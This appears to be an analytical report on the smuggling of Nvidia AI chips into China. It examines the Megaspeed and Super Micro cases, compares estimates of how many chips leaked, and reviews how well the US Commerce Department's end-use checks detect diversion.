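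In *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) used corporate records to link Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. Bloomberg reported on 28 November that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. This strengthens the suspicion about Megaspeed, but the shared link to Huang does not prove that the chips came from the company. Others were also smuggling Blackwell chips into China, and Epoch AI believes that Megaspeed and Super Micro's Company-1 are different companies. Epoch AI's model of the Megaspeed case includes the possibility that none of the missing chips were diverted.

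### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

Throughout 2025 Nvidia maintained that it had no evidence of diversion. *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, a Tom's Hardware article on Megaspeed, noted this position that December. Nvidia later said the claims against Megaspeed had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year".

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling in public, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

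Huang qualified the admission by saying that Nvidia had complied with export rules and had never knowingly sold to a customer who diverted chips. He said the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), and that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. He replied that "it was not a lie" when Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public with his earlier denials.

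His account of the inspections is harder to reconcile with those denials. He testified that Nvidia had wanted to examine Megaspeed's boxed servers, but "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Teter then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list in June 2025. That November, Nvidia said its checks had found everything where it should be. It already knew that Megaspeed had obstructed some of those checks, but outside readers of the statement could not have known this.

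Nvidia has also given different reasons for the ban. According to a person familiar with the conversation, Teter told a White House official in 2026 that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, has acknowledged an affair with her that he did not report to Nvidia's board. Whatever effect this had, Nvidia had a financial interest in the customer it was auditing, which had bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. A regime that relied on the manufacturer's count would need someone else to check how the chips were counted, including which boxes nobody had opened.

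### What exposed the cases

The next table separates the earliest known sign of trouble from the evidence that investigators or reporters gathered later. The earliest sign may not have been what alerted the authorities.

| Source of evidence | Earliest known sign | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's checks on the buyer | Super Micro; English, Kelly and Zheng | – |
| Export, import or payment records | ALX | Megaspeed |
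| Government monitoring by undisclosed methods | Megaspeed | – |
| Anonymous tip | Singapore | – |
| Private messages | – | Super Micro; English, Kelly and Zheng; ALX |
| Camera footage | – | Super Micro |
| Journalists | – | Megaspeed; Aperia's H800 servers |
| Border search | None known | – |
| Unclear | Hao Global; Janford; Lui; Keelung | – |

Routine paperwork and the questions it raised provided the earliest known sign of smuggling in three of the five cases where one is known. Megaspeed might be a fourth, depending on what the Commerce Department was monitoring. Paperwork did better than expected given how easily documents can be forged, but nine cases are too few to support a percentage, and the four with no known first sign could change the result.

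In the cases where records helped, someone compared information from two sources. ALX's export destinations did not match its payments, Megaspeed's imports did not match Nvidia's inventory, and the end user named to an American chip maker could not be verified in Thailand. A false end-use statement can look normal by itself, but it becomes useful evidence when a bank, landlord, foreign customs office or other party has a record that the smuggler did not write.

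But suspicion did not always stop the chips. A seller's check clearly prevented the sale only in the English case. At Super Micro, insiders allegedly overcame compliance staff's holds on shipments, and Megaspeed kept importing after the US government opened its investigation.

Messages came later and helped prosecutors secure convictions. Prosecutors generally have to show that a defendant knew the declaration was false, and messages with instructions to hide China's involvement are much better proof of that than an incorrect form. A declaration regime would not always need such proof, because an inspector could demand an explanation for 50,000 missing chips without first establishing who lied.

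Journalists have also found smuggling that does not appear in the court cases. Epoch AI's database includes five smugglers or dealers known from investigative reporting, who together handled about 9,300 chips. One, who called himself William, arranged a $120 million order. Smugglers and dealers can be open about their business, partly because selling these chips is not illegal within China and they need to attract customers.

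Chinese universities, like the Russian importers, had no reason to hide restricted chips from their own government, so their purchases can also leave records. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts that Chinese universities and research institutes awarded between July 2025 and January 2026. Separately, it used trade data to identify 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China, worth about $13.4 million in total. These amounts are tiny compared with Super Micro's sales, but C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

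Prosecutors usually brought charges one to three years after the first alleged shipment. When they charged the three men in the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 had been gone for ten months. Authorities in Keelung acted early enough to seize 56 servers, and officers in Florida stopped two shipments before they left. Both cases involved far fewer chips than the Super Micro or Megaspeed cases.

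## How much leaks: estimating the share of chips diverted

The known smuggling cases involve many chips, but they are not enough to calculate a leakage rate, which is the share of controlled chips that reached forbidden users. Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers have to estimate their number. The total to divide by is easier to find, but the rate depends heavily on which total researchers choose.

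In April 2026 Epoch AI published a median estimate that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly three quarters of it in that year. For comparison, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counts about 460,000 H100e that Chinese buyers lawfully bought from foreign companies, 904,000 that Chinese companies made, and 1,026,000 that Chinese users rent abroad, plus smuggled chips. The table uses these figures but replaces ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's.

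| Total | Size in H100e | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide | About 20 million | 3% |
| Chips available to Chinese users, including rented ones | About 3.0 million | 22% |
| Chips physically in China | About 2.0 million | 33% |
| Foreign companies' chips physically in China | About 1.1 million | 59% |

Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This is defensible, since smuggled chips are 3% of the world's total. But they are a third of the chips in China, which is the share that would matter for an agreement limiting computing power there. An inspector who did not know about them would have a poor idea of what China could do. Even 3% is a lot of computing power. Epoch AI points out that it amounts to 660,000 H100e, about what xAI, a leading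 American AI company, had at the time. However, the smuggled chips have many owners, and ChinaTalk doubts how useful they are in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them.

A leakage rate for the countries that chips pass through would also be useful, but the data allow only a rough estimate, and only for Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap of $3.2 billion, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of "graphics-processing units" to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Adding the 2024 exports and the $2.74 billion that Tom's Hardware reported for April 2025 gives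 a total of about $10 billion over 16 months.

The 32% obtained by dividing $3.2 billion by $10 billion is not a reliable leakage rate. The $3.2 billion covers eight more months than the $10 billion, which inflates the result. The exports from Taiwan probably include many ordinary computers, which would make the result too low as a rate for AI chips. No comparable figures cover Singapore, Thailand and the other transit countries together.

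### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways, from how many had left lawful supply chains (diversion) and from how many were on sale in China (resale). Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts with public allegations about 157,000 chips, equal to about 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed's missing chips for 111,000. Ten smaller cases make up the other 30,000. The H100e total exceeds the chip count because many of the chips are B200s, each with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

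The basic formula is:

smuggled total = alleged total × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

If authorities and journalists learn of only a quarter of all diverted chips, the true total is four times the number they know about. If all the allegations are true, that total is 282,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1,128,000 H100e, more than twice the median of 530,000 from Epoch AI's own diversion model.

The simple sum overshoots because it leaves out the discounts for doubtful allegations. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then takes off a further amount for inaccurate reporting, on the assumption that reports are about 80% accurate. With the midpoint of each range, the sum looks like this:

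| | Alleged H100e | Share counted | H100e counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | 75% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| All cases | 282,000 | | 191,000 |
| All cases, at 80% accuracy | | | 153,000 |

Dividing 153,000 by 0.25 gives 612,000, which is much closer to 530,000. The remaining difference of about 80,000 probably arises because midpoints are a crude substitute for whole ranges. To reach 530,000 with a detection rate of 25%, the model must typically count about 132,000 H100e, just under half of the alleged total.

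### The Monte Carlo step

A single calculation using midpoints doesn't show how uncertain the answer is. Epoch AI therefore used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. Values that the researchers consider more likely come up more often.

In one made-up draw, $2.1 billion of the Super Micro servers and 12,000 of Megaspeed's chips reached China, reports are 85% accurate and the detection rate is 18%, which gives a total of about 830,000 H100e. Another draw might have $1.4 billion of servers, 40,000 Megaspeed chips, 75% accuracy and a detection rate of 45%, for a total of about 330,000. After many thousands of draws, the computer sorts the totals. The middle one is the median, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

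An interval of this kind summarises what the researchers believed about the inputs, unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, which comes from randomly sampling people. If the researchers misjudged the detection rate, more draws would not correct the mistake.

### The effect of the detection rate

The next table repeats the hand calculation with different detection rates.

| Detection rate | Total if all allegations are true | Total with the discounts |
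|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 H100e | 1,530,000 H100e |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

The discounted totals range from 191,000 to 1.53 million, and the 90% interval of Epoch AI's diversion model ranges from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone could therefore produce almost all of the interval's width.

Epoch AI gives two versions of the detection rate used in its model. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10–80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote is more likely to match the model. Quantities that could be several times too high or too low are commonly modeled with a lognormal distribution, whose median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. That gives a median of 24.5% for the footnote's interval and 28.3% for the main text's.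 The difference mainly affects the lowest plausible total, which is about a quarter lower with an upper end of 80% than with one of 60%.

### Where the 25% comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for diverted AI chips. Epoch AI based its figure partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smugglers also commit financial fraud. It also argues that detecting diversion is easier than intercepting it, since catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier sales.

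Both points are reasonable, but the borrowed rates are less well supported for chips. Tax authorities can audit taxpayers at random to find evasion that nobody suspected. No one has audited a random sample of the world's AI chips, so we have no comparable way to learn what investigators miss.

The detection rate also has to be a share of computing power, while a rate for fraud may be a share of cases. Suppose there are ten smuggling schemes, nine with 1,000 chips each and one with 80,000, and the authorities find only the largest. They have detected 10% of the schemes but about 90% of the chips. If large schemes are easier to notice, which seems likely, a rate based on cases would lead researchers to overestimate the total number of smuggled chips.

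Delays in making cases public have the opposite effect, lowering the detection rate measured at any given time. Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 long before the indictment made the case public, and other investigations were probably still secret when Epoch AI compiled its list. The measured rate for chips smuggled in 2025 will rise for some years as cases come out.

Serial numbers would allow a better estimate. If reporters photographed the serial numbers of 100 smuggled servers in China and 30 were already in investigators' files, investigators would know of roughly 30% of the trade, provided the sample was representative. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. Epoch AI could not make this comparison with the Financial Times's report of $1 billion of chips on sale in China between April and July 2025, because there was no way to tell how many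 of the Super Micro servers popular with dealers in that report had come through Company-1.

### Counting the sellers in China

The resale estimate relies on advertisements by dealers in China. Epoch AI took the method and many of the numbers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) multiplies the number of vendors selling restricted chips by the quantity each sells.

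CNAS estimated that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 that summer and been in direct contact with 25 of them. CNAS assumed that the true number could be half that, because some vendors had no real stock or ran several online shops, or double, because some did not advertise. It estimated that each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

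By the square-root rule, the middle of these ranges is about 75 dealers each selling about 1,600 chips a year, or roughly 118,000 chips in total. Some buyers import chips themselves, so Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of the chips pass through dealers (90% interval: 57–96%). Dividing 118,000 by 0.82 gives about 144,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI's final median for that year, which also uses evidence from the diversion side, is 169,000.

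For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of vendors to 20–200, because fewer journalists had counted them. It also allowed for much larger sales between April and July, when the US had stopped H20 exports. According to the Financial Times, one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in those months.

The simulation also needs a rule for how far vendors' sales rise and fall together. Applying one random figure to all of them would make every vendor tiny in some draws and enormous in others, so the interval for total sales would be far too wide. If each vendor's figure were independent, the large and small ones would mostly cancel out and the interval would be too narrow. Epoch AI compromised by letting vendors' sales vary partly together and partly independently.

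Sales per vendor are the weakest part of this estimate. The news reports that CNAS collected implied an average of about 200 chips per vendor a year, close to the bottom of the range it used. At that rate, 75 vendors would have sold 15,000 chips. CNAS assumed higher sales because journalists had found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers might have escaped journalists' notice.

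Evidence given to the US Congress supports the higher figures. According to Allen's *Written Testimony*, eight smuggling networks showed reporters from The Information that they had completed deals worth more than $100 million each. One smuggler's order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the eight networks handled at least 16,000 chips, more than the 15,000 that 75 vendors would have sold at 200 each.

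Adding up vendors' sales can overcount chips, because the same chip may pass from an importer to a wholesaler to a shop and be counted three times. Advertised stock can be overcounted too. CNAS found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards on three Chinese websites. Listings that stated their stock averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards, which would imply roughly 100,000 GPUs across all the listings. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, because some listings may be fake and several sellers could be offering the same servers.

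### Combining the two sides

The resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averaged draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model because court documents contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is closer to the resale figure even though diversion has more weight. Both models occasionally produce very high totals but can't go below zero. Averaging a very high draw from one model with an ordinary draw from the other still gives a high total, which pulls the combined median up.

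Averaging also narrowed the interval, which is justified only if the two models' errors are largely unrelated. If Epoch AI had instead picked one of the two models at random for each draw, the interval would have stayed about as wide as those of the individual models. Epoch AI writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, but its diversion model alone does not support that much confidence, because that model's interval extends down to 180,000.

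Epoch AI averages the two estimates instead of adding them, so a chip that appears in both an indictment and a Chinese dealer's stock is not counted twice in the total. The overlap does make the estimates less independent, since five smugglers and dealers appear in both sets of evidence and the same newspaper investigations influenced both models.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two other public estimates come out in the same region.

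| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | About 17,500–780,000 | Vendors, sales per vendor, possible cloud fronts |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million | CNAS for 2024; a similar model for 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million | Known cases and detection rate; CNAS's vendor model |

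CNAS added a route that Epoch AI's vendor model lacks, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy chips directly from server builders and send some of them on to China. It assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips and diverting 40–99% of them. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 4,000 diverted chips, and multiplying the highest gives 990,000. CNAS thought it only about 20% likely that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024 alongside small shell companies. The charges in the Super Micro case, if true, suggest they were using something like it by 2025.

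CNAS acknowledged that its approach probably understates the difficulty of smuggling, because it looked for ways smuggling could succeed. In October 2023, the same researchers had been far off in the other direction, giving a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. That number is about a tenth of their later median estimate.

Some of CNAS's supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's revenue reflects where Nvidia sent its bills, not where it shipped its chips. CNAS treated the figure as exports to Singapore and inferred that a reasonable share of the chips was really going to China.

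Epoch AI dates the ChinaTalk estimate to April 2025, which cannot be right. The estimate covers all of 2025, and ChinaTalk raised its median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to news of the Super Micro case, which became public in March 2026. The correct date is probably April 2026.

ChinaTalk reached 452,000 by adding its 312,000 H100e for 2025 to CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024, counting each CNAS chip as one H100. Many were weaker A100s, and Epoch AI converts the CNAS median to about 103,000 H100e, which would lower the total to about 415,000. ChinaTalk also combined the two yearly intervals by adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends. Both years are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the combined interval is wider than a true 90% interval unless the errors in the two years move together.

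The three estimates agree, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because they share sources. ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024, Epoch AI used CNAS's vendor numbers, and both relied on the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times report for 2025. The people who made the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates also gave Epoch AI feedback on its work. If CNAS overestimated sales per vendor, all three medians are too high.

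ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* checks its figure for China's total computing power by separately estimating how much China would need to train and run its AI models. The two methods give a range of 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e. But smuggled chips are only about 16% of ChinaTalk's total, so an error in its much larger estimate for rented chips could easily hide it if there had been no smuggling, or twice as much as estimated.

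### Dependence on two cases

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up 89% of the alleged computing power in Epoch AI's list. The hand-calculated total is the alleged computing power reduced by 20% and then divided by 0.25, so an error of one H100e in either case changes the total by 3.2 H100e.

The total of 612,000 H100e falls to about 434,000 if Megaspeed diverted nothing, and rises to about 790,000 if all 50,000 of its missing chips went to China. Counting only the $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China in spring 2025, and none of Megaspeed's chips, lowers the total to about 190,000.

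The evidence on Megaspeed remains contradictory. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia "counted every one" of its chips. Huang's later testimony about the unopened boxes makes this hard to accept without an independent count. Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000 still seems appropriate.

Multiplying such large cases to account for undetected smuggling is also questionable. A detection rate of 25% implies that for every chip in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, smugglers moved three others that nobody had noticed by April 2026. Many dealers with a few hundred chips each may have escaped discovery, but it is less clear that a dozen companies could each have hidden purchases of a billion dollars.

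A later allegation makes this more plausible. Grunewald reports that two people who know the Megaspeed executive Alice Huang told The Information she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The shipments were allegedly worth at least $7.5 billion and went through Chinese companies. If this is true, and the chips are separate from those in Epoch AI's list, then the 157,000 chips known in April were at most 40% of the total, and the 80% detection rate was far too high. But the shipments may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases, and some may have taken place in 2026. The allegation also rests on only two anonymous sources, so it is not strong enough to replace the earlier estimate.

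### Evidence from trade data

Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on CNAS's assumptions. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese records. At about $34,000 per GPU, the average value of Megaspeed's imports, that gap would represent about 94,000 chips. This is about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000, a plausible share for one route among several.

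If the gap reflects smuggling, some importers must have declared their servers on arrival in China, as Russian importers did with Western electronics. But part of the gap may come from servers built in Malaysia and lawfully resold through somewhere like Hong Kong. Some servers may also have contained no AI chips.

The highest recent estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). The firm compares the number of GPUs leaving factories with the number installed in known data centres outside China, and has long found that more leave than are installed. A declaration regime would calculate unaccounted-for chips in a similar way, but from declarations instead of a commercial model and private sources. Chips in any data centre that the firm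 had missed would look as if they had been smuggled.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* estimates that 1.5 gigawatts could power as many as 1.5 million GPUs, or one kilowatt each. An H100 needs more than that once the server and cooling are included, so the number of chips is probably lower. But newer chips do more computing per watt, and with most plausible mixes of chips, 1.5 gigawatts would power the equivalent of at least a million H100s.

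SemiAnalysis's figure covers a longer period than Epoch AI's, which helps explain why it seems much higher than Epoch AI's median. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis published its figure in November 2026. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, about 480,000 H100e a year, the total would have reached roughly 1.1 million by then. The two estimates are therefore compatible, although Epoch AI had thought that the disruption of several large operations might reduce smuggling.

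The public part of the SemiAnalysis argument is based on prices. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of server shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units, and got $350,000 to $450,000 per unit in 2026, far too much for ordinary servers. They put the trade at a minimum of about $11 billion for the year. At $400,000 for a server with eight GPUs, $11 billion would buy 220,000 GPUs, or around 550,000 H100e if they were all B200s.

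A server with a high price probably contains AI chips, but its sale may have been legal, because the US has allowed some H200 sales to China since December 2025. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under that policy. At the same price per server, they would account for roughly $2 billion of the $11 billion. Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. That ratio is much weaker evidence, because China's figure would also include ordinary servers that traders bought in Taiwan and resold through other countries.

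### What official figures add

The US government has published quantities for individual cases but no estimate of the total. ChinaTalk hoped that the government had a better estimate in secret. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, based on 11 tactics available to smugglers from purchase to transshipment. The number of tactics is a reason to doubt that the detection rate is high, but it doesn't show how many chips got through.

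A figure from a Chinese government speech, cited in a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, might help estimate how many chips were smuggled. The speech put China's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If officials were counting 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting ChinaTalk's estimates for lawful imports and Chinese-made chips would leave about 240,000 H100e of smuggled chips. If they were counting 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, the total would be only 800,000 H100e and the remainder would be negative.

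Even with the right conversion, the remainder would be unreliable. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for Chinese-made chips alone runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, a range more than twice the size of the remainder. Owners of smuggled chips may also have left them out of official returns. A stock account can measure leakage much better than a simulation can, but only if the errors in the declared stocks and production figures are smaller than the amount that might be missing.

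Seizures provide the most certain figures and by far the smallest. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026 customs seized 72 server units declared as "computer components". They were worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million (the headline uses Singapore dollars). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second shipment, worth $12.2 million and declared as electric components.

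Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, worth about $9.5 billion at $34,000 each. The two Malaysian seizures equal about 0.3% of that, and adding the 56 servers Taiwanese authorities seized in Keelung would raise the share to roughly 0.5%. If a quarter of all diversion is eventually discovered, nearly all of that quarter is discovered after the chips have gone.

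## Government end-use checks and on-site inspections

Customs officers seize so few AI chips that most diversion can only be discovered after delivery, when somebody visits the declared buyer and looks for the goods. BIS does this through end-use checks, in which officials visit foreign buyers. In a pre-licence check, they try to establish that the buyer is genuine before BIS decides on a licence. In a post-shipment verification, they check whether the delivered goods are there and what the buyer is doing with them.

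### How BIS carries out a check

The fullest public description of the process is in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published in May. The office audits the department to which BIS belongs. Its auditors divided a check into five steps:

1. Targeting: a BIS specialist searches shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, and proposes checks to a supervisor.
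2. Scheduling: the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and BIS arranges the visit with the US embassy.
3. Inspection: an export control officer stationed abroad, or a special agent sent from the US, visits the final destination, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. Documentation: the specialist enters the results and a recommended rating in BIS's case system within five days. A supervisor reviews them and closes the check.
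5. Reporting: if the result is bad, the specialist puts the companies involved on a watch list and takes any further steps the rating requires.

There are three possible ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow | None |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of unauthorised use, diversion or another violation | Watch list and an investigative lead |
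| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused or had no office at the address | Watch list and, in some cases, nomination to the Unverified List |

BIS uses the watch list to select licence applications for closer screening. The public Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm.

Scheduling a check gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. American officers usually cannot avoid giving some notice, because they have no authority to enter a building in Malaysia uninvited.

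An unverified rating should be more alarming for AI chips than for ordinary electronics, because a trader may have used up or resold a box of components, but an honest owner of several hundred servers should be able to say which data centre they are in.

### Checks related to Russia

The May audit covered fiscal years 2022 and 2023 (October 2021 to September 2023), when officers carried out 676 checks that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS was already refusing licences for high-risk goods to both countries, so the specialists concentrated on goods that might reach them through other countries.

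| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

Officers found signs of a violation in about 6% of these checks and could not complete another 14%. These figures are not rates of cheating, because specialists picked shipments that looked risky, and violations should be more common among those than among exports in general. Checks can also miss violations, since a favourable rating only means that the officer saw nothing wrong. The figures cover many kinds of goods and are not specific to AI chips.

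It isn't clear how well the specialists chose what to check. The auditors interviewed all eight and found that each had their own method. One searched shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. Most did not mention using BIS's targeting guidelines, and one did not know them. They searched millions of shipping records by hand, a task a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". AI servers should be easier to search for, since few companies make them and a single shipment can be worth millions of dollars.

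The auditors then examined 157 of the checks in detail: all 132 with a bad result and 25 favourable ones they selected. In 111 of the 157, the specialists had not put the shipping records or other supporting evidence in the case system. They later supplied more documents for 79 of the 111. For seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's report of the trip. A supervisor who approved a rating without these records was relying largely on the officer's summary.

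Follow-up was just as haphazard. Of the 94 unverified parties, specialists never put 15 on the watch list, and they added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. They added one party 706 days after BIS had closed the check. One company did not answer BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive the goods. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

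Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead. BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus in the period and had closed only seven, too few for the auditors to judge how it handled such cases. They generally take four to five years.

BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations. It also defended the checks as effective, pointing out that almost 20% had ended in a result other than favourable. Most of those were unverified checks, though. Learning that a buyer cannot be found is useful if somebody acts on it, and in many of these cases nobody did for months or years.

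The same office had already raised these problems in March 2020, when it criticised inconsistent targeting and checks left open for years. BIS responded with guides that only explained how to enter data in the case system.

### Checks in China and Hong Kong

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), followed in June. It covered the 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

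| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

The figure of one verification for every 14,600 exports is a slightly unfair comparison because the total covers exports of every kind. BIS had objected to a similar comparison in the May audit, arguing that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm goods, pose no security risk.

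The ratio is also weak evidence about smuggled AI chips. After October 2022 an exporter needed a licence to send the best chips to China, so smugglers usually declared another destination. An officer looking for those chips would have gone to Malaysia or Singapore, which this audit did not cover.

The backlog is more worrying. BIS had left 99 of the 642 verifications open for months or years. Nobody had carried out 23 of those 99, which covered goods worth $1.75 million in total, about the price of five or six H100 servers. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but specialists had not rated the results and submitted them for closure. BIS gives them ten days to do this after an officer reports a favourable result and five days after an unfavourable one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

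Some of these files contained bad results, but specialists had failed to put the Chinese parties in 13 of them on the watch list and had not opened investigative leads for five. BIS's managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. The bureau's case system cannot send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each record to see whether it is overdue.

In its reply of 8 May, BIS accepted both recommendations, to monitor verifications from approval to closure and to report on them regularly to the head of enforcement. It rejected the auditors' conclusion that it "has not taken adequate action", arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, and blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses. The auditors replied that these checks are BIS's primary means of verifying that nobody has diverted the goods.

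### Staff and money

In the two years covered by the May audit, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten places abroad. Two special agents based in the US travelled to countries the officers didn't cover. The auditors counted 2,988 end-use checks of all kinds, or about 1,500 a year. If the officers and agents had carried out all of them, each would have done about 115 a year.

Congress has since provided money to hire more officers. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap between BIS's resources and its duties. They suggest that BIS begin accrediting private auditors to do some of the inspections.

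For AI chips alone, the number of visits may be manageable. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects once a year would take up about 8% of 1,500 annual checks. But inspecting a data centre properly takes much longer than checking whether a trading company has an office.

### How many checks are enough

The Inspector General's office asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, saying an arbitrary target would make officers rush. But the number doesn't have to be arbitrary, because probability theory gives a starting point.

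Suppose that a share p of all declarations is false, and that an inspector who checks a false one sees through the deception with probability q. A check on a declaration chosen at random then exposes a false one with probability pq, and fails to do so with probability 1 − pq. If the checks are independent, the probability that n of them all fail is (1 − pq)^n. Therefore:

chance of finding at least one false declaration = 1 − (1 − pq)^n

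The table assumes that 1% of declarations are false.

| Chance of seeing through a deception (q) | Chance of finding one with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.5 | 78% | About 600 |
| 0.2 | 45% | About 1,500 |
| 0.05 | 14% | About 6,000 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

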